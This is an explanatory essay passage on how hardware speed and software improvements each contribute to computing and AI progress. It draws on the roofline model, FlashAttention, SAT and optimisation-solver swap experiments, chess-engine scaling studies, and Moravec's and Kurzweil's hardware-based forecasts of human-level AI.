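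Processors that depend on each other's results also have to exchange data. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who forecast AI progress from MIPS figures, ran into this problem with Thinking Machines' CM-2 computer. He described it in a reply to Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Several AI laboratories had CM-2s with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. They worked well for problems that fitted the grid, such as simulating a material divided into cells.

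Moravec's program combined a robot's sensor readings into a map. The readings and the map were separate grids, which the program repeatedly had to line up in different ways, and this meant moving data between processors. During a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, Moravec tried about half a dozen ways of arranging the program, but communication delays kept it from exceeding about 40 MIPS. The computer on his desk delivered 20 MIPS, so two of them would have matched that speed for much less money and trouble.

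Moravec was recalling one program six years later, but he adds that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. He had better results with ordinary workstations, sometimes running learning programs on a few dozen of them for weeks over the holidays.

### The roofline rule

A simple rule estimates how much waiting for memory can cost. A chip's memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that it can move to and from main memory. If a program does a certain number of operations for each byte it moves, then

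attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson named this the roofline model in 2009 because its graph slopes upward and then goes flat.

Nvidia's B200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small cores that work in parallel. AI companies use it to train and run models. Its peak rate for 16-bit numbers is about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, and its memory bandwidth is about 8 trillion bytes per second. To reach the peak, a program must therefore do at least 281 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory.

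| Task, using 16-bit numbers | Operations per byte | Attainable rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two large matrices | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.06% |
| Generating text for one user | 1 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Generating text for 100 users at once | 100 | 800 | 36% |
| Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | 1,365 | 2,250 | 100% |

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it in one multiplication and one addition, which makes one operation per byte. If the chip serves 100 users together, it can read each parameter once and use it 100 times. (These figures leave out the extra memory that each user's conversation needs.)

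A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 billion bytes. The B200 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read them and reads them all for each token, so it can give a single user at most about 57 tokens per second. A chip with twice the peak rate and the same bandwidth would have the same limit. Storing each parameter in one byte would double the limit without changing the hardware.

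The same rule helps explain why the supercomputer LineShine reached about 80% of its peak rate on Linpack, which does many operations on each number it fetches, but only 0.8% on HPCG, which does few. But the roofline is only an upper limit. It assumes that the chip moves data and calculates at the same time without ever waiting, and it leaves out interpreters, serial work and communication between chips.

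### FlashAttention

A program can run faster by doing more arithmetic if that lets it move less data. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token in a text to the others. Attention gives every pair of tokens a score, so a text of 1,000 tokens has a table of a million scores. It then turns each row into weights that add up to one and uses them to form a weighted average.

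The standard implementation writes the whole table to main memory and reads it back for each stage. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the small, fast memory on the chip, and it never stores the full table. Each weight depends on the total for its entire row, so FlashAttention keeps a running total and rescales its earlier partial results as new scores come in. When training needs the scores again later, FlashAttention recomputes them.

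Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with standard attention, which gives mathematically the same result, on an Nvidia A100 using the dimensions of the language model GPT-2. FlashAttention did about 13% more operations, but it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 billion bytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. At the A100's bandwidth of roughly 1.5 trillion bytes per second, the standard version spent at least 26 milliseconds moving data.

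### Do equal operation counts give equal running times?

Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) tested operation counts more systematically in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, presented at the software engineering conference EASE. They repeated a study that Asperti and colleagues had run on a 2019 laptop GPU, this time using an Nvidia RTX 4090, a 2022 desktop GPU with 16 times as many cores.

Both studies timed convolutional layers, which are common in image-recognition networks. Such a layer slides a small grid of numbers, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The image has several channels, such as its red, green and blue values, and the layer produces new ones. The FLOP count is twice the product of the image's width and height, the kernel's width and height, and the numbers of input and output channels. Researchers can therefore enlarge the kernel and shrink the image without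 changing the count.

Barba Roque and Cruz ran each layer 2,000 times and averaged the running times. In one experiment, they increased the kernel's width from 1 to 30 and reduced the image's width to keep the FLOP count roughly constant. The running time still rose approximately with the square of the kernel's width, because a GPU can work on many image positions at once but is less able to divide the work within a large kernel.

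In one odd exception, the running time with 150 channels dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the kernel's width passed 19. From there on, the layer ran faster than one with 100 channels, although it required 2.25 times as many operations.

Other experiments added operations gradually, but the running time rose in sudden steps. For example, it jumped when the number of output channels reached about 193, and again at 257, 385 and 513. Layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17% to 20% faster than the rest, so a layer with 300 channels could finish before one with 299. The paper suggests that slightly larger inputs may overflow a cache, or that Nvidia's software may switch to a different convolution algorithm. If the software did switch, it may also have performed a different number of operations than the theoretical count.

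Asperti and colleagues had proposed a correction, called α-FLOPs, which multiplies the FLOP count by

((S_K + β(S − S_K)) / S)^γ

Here S is the number of positions in the image, and S_K is 1 for the smallest kernel and grows slowly with kernel size. Researchers find β and γ by fitting the formula to times measured on a particular GPU. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.8, the starting values for Barba Roque and Cruz's fit, the correction for the smallest kernel falls from 1 for a single position towards 0.025 for a very large image, so an operation on the large image counts for about a fortieth as much as one on a single position.

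On the RTX 4090, the corrected estimates were within about 5% of the measured times in one experiment that varied the channels and used tiny images. They were far too low in most of the others. In the worst case, the typical error was 82% of the range of measured times. The formula does not account separately for the number of channels, which mattered a lot on the newer GPU.

The formula's failure is weaker evidence than the unequal times. The original study did not publish its timing or fitting code, its software versions or the data used for fitting, and the code it did publish contained an unexplained scaling factor. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess at these details, and they acknowledge that their own fitting may be partly to blame for the failure. The original study also found that running time rises in steps as the number of output channels increases, but it measured far fewer sizes,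 so Barba Roque and Cruz cannot tell whether the large differences in time between nearly identical layers are new. Both studies found, without relying on any fitting and on very different GPUs, that layers with equal FLOP counts take different times.

### Utilisation in AI training

Training a large language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which suits GPUs well, but companies usually get less than half of the peak rate. In 2024 Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, ran at 430 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on 8,192 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 43% of peak. On 16,384 GPUs it ran at 400 trillion per GPU, or 41%, so doubling the number of GPUs raised the total rate by a factor of 1.86. When Meta trained the model on much longer texts, the rate fell to 38% of peak.

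These percentages apply only while training is running. During one 54-day period, Meta had 466 interruptions, many caused by faulty hardware, but still kept the system training productively more than 90% of the time.

Utilisation also depends on which operations people count. C++Now's *MatMul Part1* (2025) lists a utilisation of 57.8% for a training run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Google reported that figure in 2022 for its PaLM model, and it includes operations that the chips repeated to avoid storing intermediate results. Google also reported 46.2% without the repeats, which is better for judging how fast training progressed. The higher figure is better for judging how busy the chips were.

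The choice of peak rate matters just as much. An H100 GPU has several, and a utilisation figure means little unless the reader knows which one was used. In 2025 Meta reported 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it trained on about 32,000 GPUs using 8-bit numbers. If these were H100s, as for the smaller Llama 4 models, utilisation was about 39% measured against the peak rate for 16-bit numbers and about 20% measured against the peak rate for 8-bit numbers, which is twice as high.

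A company can therefore shorten a training run either by using fewer operations or by running more operations per second on the same chips. Anyone measuring AI software progress has to separate the two.

### When a faster program gives a slightly different answer

Many of these speed-ups change the output a little. Vector instructions and multiple cores change the order in which a program adds numbers, which changes how decimal results are rounded. In the MIT example, the compiler made full use of vector instructions only with a special setting, because the usual rules for decimal arithmetic forbid such reordering.

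Lower precision makes the differences larger. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in AI, has only eight binary digits of precision, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. A program that starts at zero and adds 1 a thousand times in this format gets stuck at 256, because it rounds 256 + 1 back to 256 every time. If it instead adds the ones in ten groups of a hundred and then adds the ten totals, it gets 1,000. AI chips usually avoid errors this large by keeping running totals in 32 bits, but smaller errors remain.

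A tiny difference in scores can change a language model's text if two possible next tokens are almost tied. In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though he had set the model to choose the highest-scoring token every time. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and they diverged further from there. The server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which can slightly change the scores.

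Rounding differences can reveal what equipment a company is using. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the GPU and software running a model from its outputs. When they had access to the model's parameters and could design inputs to bring out the differences, they distinguished between GPUs with 84% to 100% accuracy. When they could only send inputs and read the outputs, they did up to three times better than random guessing.

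## What happens when old programs run on new machines, and new programs on old ones?

Programs and machines have improved together, so a faster result does not show which of them caused the improvement. Researchers can learn more by testing all four combinations, including the old program on the new machine and the new program on the old machine. People have done this, in whole or in part, with logic problems, industrial planning and chess.

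### Logic problems

A SAT solver is a program that works out whether a set of true-or-false variables can meet a list of conditions, which engineers use, for example, to check circuit designs. SAT solvers suit a swap experiment because their developers have used the same input format since 1993, so a solver from 1996 can read the same files as one from 2019.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider chose three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a 467 MHz Pentium III computer from 1999 and on a 3 GHz server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

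| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers averaged 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. On this measure, two decades of software progress improved results slightly more than two decades of hardware progress. But if a problem counts as solved when at least one of the three solvers finished it, both pairings solved 124.

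The old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old computer. Changing the computer alone added 27, changing the solvers alone added 41, and changing both added 138. About half of the improvement therefore appears only when both change, and there is no obvious rule for dividing that half between hardware and software. Some of it may come from the scoring, which counts a problem only if it is solved in under 15 minutes. One speed-up can bring many problems close to that limit, and a second can then take them under it.

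The big advance in SAT solving was clause learning, which became the dominant method in the late 1990s. The older method guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the conditions then force, and guesses another. When it reaches a contradiction, it undoes the latest guess.

Suppose two of the conditions are "a is false, or y is false, or z is true" and "a is false, or y is false, or z is false". If a and y are both true, z would have to be both true and false. A solver that starts by guessing that a is true may guess ten other variables before it sets y to true and hits the contradiction. The older method then sets y to false and continues, but each time it changes one of the ten variables, it may set y to true again and hit the same contradiction, up to 1,024 times in all. A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction back to a and y and adds the condition "a and y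 are not both true". From then on, it sets y to false as soon as a is true.

All six solvers in the table already learn clauses, so the software gain there comes from later refinements, such as simplifying the conditions before and during the search and discarding learned conditions that don't help. To measure the effect of clause learning itself, Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. Knuth's solver without clause learning finished 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while the version with clause learning finished 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

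New hardware can also help the older method. In another run, Fichte and colleagues added a preprocessor, which simplifies the conditions before the search starts. The solver without clause learning then solved 4 problems on the old computer and 45 on the new one, which is more than the clause-learning version solved on the old computer.

Fichte and colleagues left out recent competition problems because some were too large for the old computer, but new solvers on new hardware probably have their greatest advantage on those large problems. They also left out solvers that use several cores, which understates what a 2019 server can do. Both computers ran modern operating systems, and nobody checked that the solvers' answers were correct.

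### Planning problems

Linear programming also has a mixed-integer version, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, because a company cannot open 0.4 of a warehouse. Solvers usually begin by ignoring that rule. If the best answer then calls for 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most two trucks and another with at least three, and repeats this as needed. It can drop any version that cannot beat the best whole-number answer found so far, but the number of versions can still grow enormously.

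Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, tested old programs on old and new computers, but could test new programs only on new computers because they do not run on the old 32-bit ones. To measure the speed-up from hardware, they ran an old program on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a recent desktop computer, which was about 20 times faster on average. To measure the speed-up from software, they ran the old and new programs on the same desktop and compared the fastest old program for each problem with the fastest new one. The new programs were about 9 times faster at linear programming and about 50 times faster at mixed-integer problems. Multiplying these by the hardware speed-up gives totals of about 180 and 1,000 times.

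Individual problems varied widely around these averages. On a problem called bell5, the time fell from 411 seconds with old software and hardware to 0.03 seconds with new, a factor of 13,700. The old solver worked through 687,056 versions of the problem and the new one through 915, or 751 times fewer. Multiplying that reduction by the average hardware gain of 20 gives about 15,000, which is roughly the total speed-up. On another problem, nw04, the old and new programs took about the same time on the new computer.

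The average speed-up of 50 covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems that both generations of programs finished, which are the ones the old methods handled best. It leaves out the most impressive cases. Of the 240 problems in the newest test collection, 149 could not be solved by any old program, even with 24 hours on the new desktop. The new programs typically solved them in 104 seconds (the geometric mean). Nobody can calculate the exact speed-up for these problems, because the old running time is unknown. For a problem that now takes 104 seconds, the gain is at least 830-fold and could be a million-fold.

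If researchers treat the old programs as having finished each unsolved problem exactly at the time limit, the average speed-up depends on the limit they choose. Koch and colleagues show that it is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. A common scoring rule, which counts each unfinished problem as taking ten times the limit, raises the 24-hour figure to 1,647. Koch and colleagues therefore report the factor of 50 and the 149 newly solvable problems separately.

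Faster hardware would have helped the old programs little. They took between two and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so a computer 12 times faster would have let them finish just 14 more within two hours. An earlier study by Andrea Lodi, which Koch and colleagues cite, also found that newer software solved more problems on identical hardware. A 1991 version of the solver CPLEX finished 15% of 1,852 problems within 30,000 seconds, and a 2007 version finished 67%.

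Other features of the study make the software gain look too large. Developers tune their programs on these public test collections, so the new programs may do less well on unfamiliar problems. The new programs could also use up to eight cores, while the old ones mostly used one. The hardware test used a program that runs on a single core, so the study counts any benefit from the other seven as a software gain.

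Much of the gain in linear programming came from better implementation. Koch and colleagues see little progress in its theory over the period, but developers got better at skipping the zeros that fill most of the matrices, and at using several cores.

### Chess

Chess has an advantage over both of the other tests, which is that a single scale covers weak and strong play. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player whose rating is d points higher should get this share of the points, with a draw counting as half a point:

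expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76% of the available points in their games, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997, had a peak rating of about 2,850.

hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how slow a computer could be and still play at that level with modern software. hippke took Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, and played about 10,000 games between it, slowed-down copies of it and older programs. With the computing power of a 300 MHz PC from 1997, Stockfish 8 still had a rating of about 3,000. It fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994. A desktop computer could therefore have beaten the world champion three years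 before Deep Blue did, if someone had written the program.

hippke calls this situation a hardware overhang, meaning that computers are already fast enough for a task but the software is not yet good enough. The size of the overhang depends on how one matches old machines to new measurements. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 follow-up, hippke counted the positions that Stockfish examines per second instead of relying on MIPS. The new estimate was that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level in 1997, while PCs running the programs of their own day reached it around 2006.

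The figures in the follow-up also support an earlier date. It lists a 1995 PC that examines 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move used in the test. The same post gives a rating of about 2,977 for that many positions per move. hippke warns that the match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few, so it is safest to say that the overhang was about a decade.

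The follow-up also shows how much a given program gains from a faster machine. Each row in this table uses a sixteenth of the computing power of the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Moving a chess program to a computer sixteen times faster raises its rating by about 900 points if the original machine was very slow, but by fewer than 100 if it was already fast. One reason may be that strong programs are hard to beat even for a perfect player. If a program draws one game in five against a perfect player and loses the rest, the perfect player scores 90%, and its rating can be at most about 380 points higher. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), by Neil Thompson and colleagues, found that progress in five areas of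 computing, including chess, depended on exponential growth in computing power.

hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, turned the experiment round. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same eight years, the PC processors that hippke compared became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. In doublings, that is five from software and three from hardware.

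In rating points, the split between hardware and software is less certain. Running Stockfish 3 with eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 points. On a public list that compares many different programs, Stockfish 13 is 379 points above Stockfish 3, so the extra computing power closes half the gap. In the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions of the program play each other, the gap is 631 points, and the extra computing power closes only 30% of it.

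Self-play inflates the difference, probably because two versions of a program play in mostly the same way. If the new version looks slightly further ahead but otherwise evaluates positions as the old one does, it will repeatedly exploit the same kinds of mistake. Other programs make different mistakes, so the improvement helps less against them. A 631-point rating lead predicts that the new version will score 97%, and a 379-point lead predicts 90%. hippke tested only games lasting 30 seconds or less, and expected the result to hold for longer ones.

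In a comment on the same post, hippke reports a match between Stockfish 13 and Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on equal modern hardware. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it about 940 points behind. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 PC, and the match implies a rating of about 2,690 on the modern machine. Hardware therefore accounts for 23% of the 1,215 points between Rebel on its old PC and Stockfish on a new one. But the old and new ratings come from separate lists, and the hardware's share is small partly because Rebel's extra computing power came at a level where it adds few points.

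### Are newer programs adapted to bigger computers?

When researchers run an old program on a new machine, they give it far more computing power than its programmers planned for, and it may do badly for that reason alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would help settle it. He divides progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers.

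Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter finds how little computing the new program needs to equal it. This measures improvement at the task the old program was designed for. In the second, the new program runs on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter finds how much computing the old program needs to catch up. This also counts any gains from adapting software to bigger machines. If the new program needed one-fiftieth as much computing as the old one at every level of play, both matches would give a factor of 50.

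hippke ran a version of this with Fritz, which won the computer chess world championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8. Christiano described the results in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay about AI forecasting. At Fritz's 1995 level, Stockfish needed about 50 times less computing. Hardware had improved by well over 1,000 times since then, so it contributed more at that level. But nobody could realistically give Fritz enough computing to reach the standard of 2015, so at that level software looks far more important. The result appeared only as graphs with a short explanation, without a full account of the method.

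Regan cites a 2014 match with a similar result, in which a then-current program on a smartphone trounced a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. Here too, the old program had much more computing power than its designers had expected.

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, Mark Xu suggested why the two matches might lead to different conclusions. In his rough model, more computing improves each algorithm up to a certain range, beyond which it adds little. An old and a new algorithm may perform similarly on a small machine, and the new one is better mainly because it can keep improving on a larger machine.

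The SAT results fit this idea. On the 2019 server, MapleSat19 solved the most problems of the three new solvers, followed by CaDiCaL and then Glucose. On the 1999 computer, the order was reversed. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation for MapleSat19's poor result there, but they suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware contributed. Among the old solvers, siege came last on the 1999 computer and first on the 2019 server.

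A swap experiment can therefore reveal that software is adapted to its machine, if the gain from new software differs between old and new machines. That part of the gain cannot be assigned to hardware or software alone, because it required both. On TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, one member argued in a 2025 thread called *The future of computer chess* that an improvement too large to fit into the 64 kilobytes of an early 1990s chess computer may be hardware progress. Another replied that, by that reasoning, software had made no progress since 1948, because programmers in the 1980s had much better hardware than Turing had in 1948.

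Swap experiments also don't count the computing used to develop the new program. Stockfish's developers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1995. The program may run well on an old PC even though nobody could have developed it on one. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had obtained with large computers, such as tables of perfect endgame play, or at least to measure its effect. He also preferred Stockfish 8 to later versions that use neural networks, whose training takes a lot of computing.

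In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that this kind of dependence may be common. There may always be plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can explore many of them only with faster machines. If so, algorithms that run on many processors at once should keep improving quickly, because parallel hardware has kept improving while the speed of single processors has grown more slowly.

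### Algorithms that hardly improved

Skilled developers have competed for decades on SAT solvers, planning software and chess programs. Most software has not had this competition, so these cases probably overstate how much a typical program has improved.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed a much wider range of problems. They used 57 textbooks to identify 113 algorithm families, each consisting of the known methods for one problem, and searched more than 1,100 research papers for improvements. They counted a new method only if it had a better worst-case growth rate. For 110 of the families, they calculated how much the number of steps had fallen at three input sizes, and compared the average yearly gain with that of processors on a standard speed test.

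| Input size | Median gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

An average rate of improvement would describe hardly any of the families. Just under half showed little or no improvement, even on large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% per year on average, typically because a method whose number of steps grew as a fixed power of the input size replaced one whose number of steps grew exponentially.

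Some families of algorithms did not improve because they already had the best possible growth rate, and others may have received little attention. Progress also came in bursts. In the maximum subarray problem, for example, the task is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious program tries every start and end point and adds up everything in between, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977, and by 1982 Jay Kadane had a method that goes through the list once. At each number, it either extends the best stretch ending just before that number or starts a new one.

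For a list of a million numbers, cutting an algorithm's steps from n³ to n is a trillion-fold improvement. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares this with a hardware gain of about 30,000-fold over 30 years. The algorithm improved that much in only five years, but the growth rate of its step count has not improved since, because any program must read the whole list.

To see whether larger constant multipliers had cancelled these gains, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The improvement was almost the same as the one estimated from growth rates. They caution that the remaining families may differ, because complicated algorithms tend to have larger multipliers and are also harder to analyse.

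The survey's rules exclude many useful improvements. It does not count methods that give approximate answers, or programs that use less memory or spread the same work over more processors. If an algorithm family went from one exponential growth rate to a lower one, Sherry and Thompson recorded no gain in speed, reasoning that large inputs remained infeasible. The refinements that let SAT solvers finish 94 problems instead of 53 on the same 1999 computer would not count either, because they did not improve the worst case.

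## What did forecasts based on hardware figures leave out?

Some of the best-known forecasts of AI start with an estimate of how many operations per second a computer needs to match the human brain. The forecaster then extends the trend in computer prices to predict when a cheap machine will be that fast. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the requirement at 100 million MIPS and expected cheap machines to meet it in the 2020s.

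Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain. He took each fibre to report on edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. The robot-vision programs he knew needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer could match the retina with

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 1 billion instructions per second

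or 1,000 MIPS. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching all of it takes 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS.

The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would devote one to what any person can do. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000. Computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months, so he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

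### The program inside the estimate

The figure of 100 instructions per detection depends on how the software is written, unlike the number of nerve fibres or the size of the brain. If a programmer could detect an edge with 10 instructions, the same calculation would give 10 million MIPS for the whole brain. With 1,000 instructions, it would give a billion. If performance doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the forecast by only about three years, which is one reason forecasters could accept rough estimates. If performance doubles every two and a half years, the same error moves the forecast by more than eight years.

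Moravec (2000) revised his own count in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, putting a well-coded detection at a few hundred instructions, although his total for the brain stayed at almost 100 million MIPS. The same article describes a much bigger change in a related program. His laboratory wanted robots to build three-dimensional maps from camera images, which for years seemed to need far too much computing. In 1992 his group found ways to cut the computing required a hundredfold. At one doubling a year, faster hardware would have taken almost seven years to provide the same gain.

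Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the close match between the two players seemed to support the estimate.

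Nobody had measured that thirtieth, and the figure of 3 million MIPS depends on how Deep Blue searched. By hippke's first estimate, Stockfish 8 plays at Kasparov's level on 68 MIPS, about 44,000 times less than Deep Blue's figure. Applying Moravec's reasoning to Stockfish means multiplying 68 by 30, which gives about 2,000 MIPS for an entire human brain, the same amount he allowed for two retinas.

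The brain's speed rating is a poor guide to how well it does a particular task. Moravec rated the brain at 100 million MIPS for seeing and moving, but he put people's general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. By his figures, the brain is slower than a pocket calculator at long division.

### The objections of 1998

The journal published comments on the paper, with Moravec's replies. Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples of AI keeping pace with hardware came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because the work seemed to need so much computing. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was a program's lack of knowledge, which a faster processor does not by itself supply.

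Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would also keep up with hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he held that under the conditions of the time, computing power determined the rate of progress.

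Language models have since provided evidence for part of each position. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The model acquired its knowledge by computation, much as Moravec expected, without anyone entering facts by hand. But Meta also needed a learning method that worked at that scale and a vast amount of writing that people had already put online, neither of which came from faster processors.

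Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the peer commentary, objected to MIPS as a measure because the result depends heavily on the test program and the type of processor. Moravec replied that the standard test suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two. That is a good answer for ordinary computers running ordinary programs, but it is less helpful for comparing a computer with a brain, because a brain can't run the tests.

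Sandberg also preferred to scale up from the retina by the number of neurons (nerve cells), which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina rather than 100,000 times. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, but the lower ratio makes it too large, because the total drops to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. His other method, which counted signals between groups of neurons, gave 10 billion MIPS, at least 1,000 times as much.

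Moravec rejected counting signals because a structure can use a lot of switching to produce little useful computation. He wrote that it is "the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." Software can also do a lot of work for little useful result, as the two Fibonacci programs show. Sandberg ended his comments by asking how much algorithms matter, but Moravec did not address the question in his reply.

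The emphasis on speed surprised Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project set out to build computers for logical reasoning, and its supporters advertised how many logical inferences per second the machines would perform. Duch thought the project had achieved little. He said intelligence requires both speed and the right structure.

In reply, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while he estimated that computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain. This is a strong argument that human intelligence requires some minimum computing power, and that early AI researchers' machines were probably far below it. But the argument doesn't establish what the minimum is, and it could be well below 100 million MIPS.

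### Did computing power set the pace?

Moravec's best evidence was the history of AI research. By his account, the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold in that time, but AI laboratories lost funding and moved to cheaper machines, then divided their money among more and more researchers. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs soon read printed text and recognised speech, and robot vehicles drove themselves across country, whereas mobile robots in the 1980s, Moravec recalled, could not reliably cross a room.

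He also found that vision programs improved in steps as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS a complicated grey patch, and at 100 MIPS a road. Faster machines also changed how people wrote the programs. On slow computers, the best programs for reading text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

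This history is close to a natural experiment, because for thirty years researchers improved their software on machines of nearly constant speed. In vision and robotics, they achieved much less than they had hoped. Their results are strong evidence against the view, common in AI laboratories at the time, that existing computers could match any human skill with the right program. But this history cannot be used to separate the effects of hardware and software after 1990, because both were improving. In Moravec's own mapping project, the hundredfold saving came from software.

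Hanson argued that if researchers' computers determined the pace of AI progress, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most of the researchers and giving their machines to the rest. Moravec worked out an example in which a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the computing power a dollar buys doubles each year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, each has a fast enough machine in year 20. If 125 researchers share all the computing, that happens in year 17, and if ten share it, in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many discoveries depend on luck.

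Hanson replied that the model still did not specify how many trials the job would take or how people and computers together determine the rate of success. He noted that if adding people worked as well as adding time, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec's hardware curve did not account for the work of finding the program.

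Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, went further than Moravec. He guessed that reprogrammable chips costing less than $6,000 could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's speed on many tasks besides chess. If so, the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 1998, and only the software was missing.

### Kurzweil and Bostrom on the missing software

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known forecaster of this kind, assumed that the human brain has 100 trillion connections between neurons, each doing 200 calculations per second. The total is 2×10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In *The Singularity*, an interview from around 2001, he expected $1,000 of computing to reach that speed in about twenty years. He acknowledged that the software was more controversial, and that without it the machine would be "just an extremely fast calculator".

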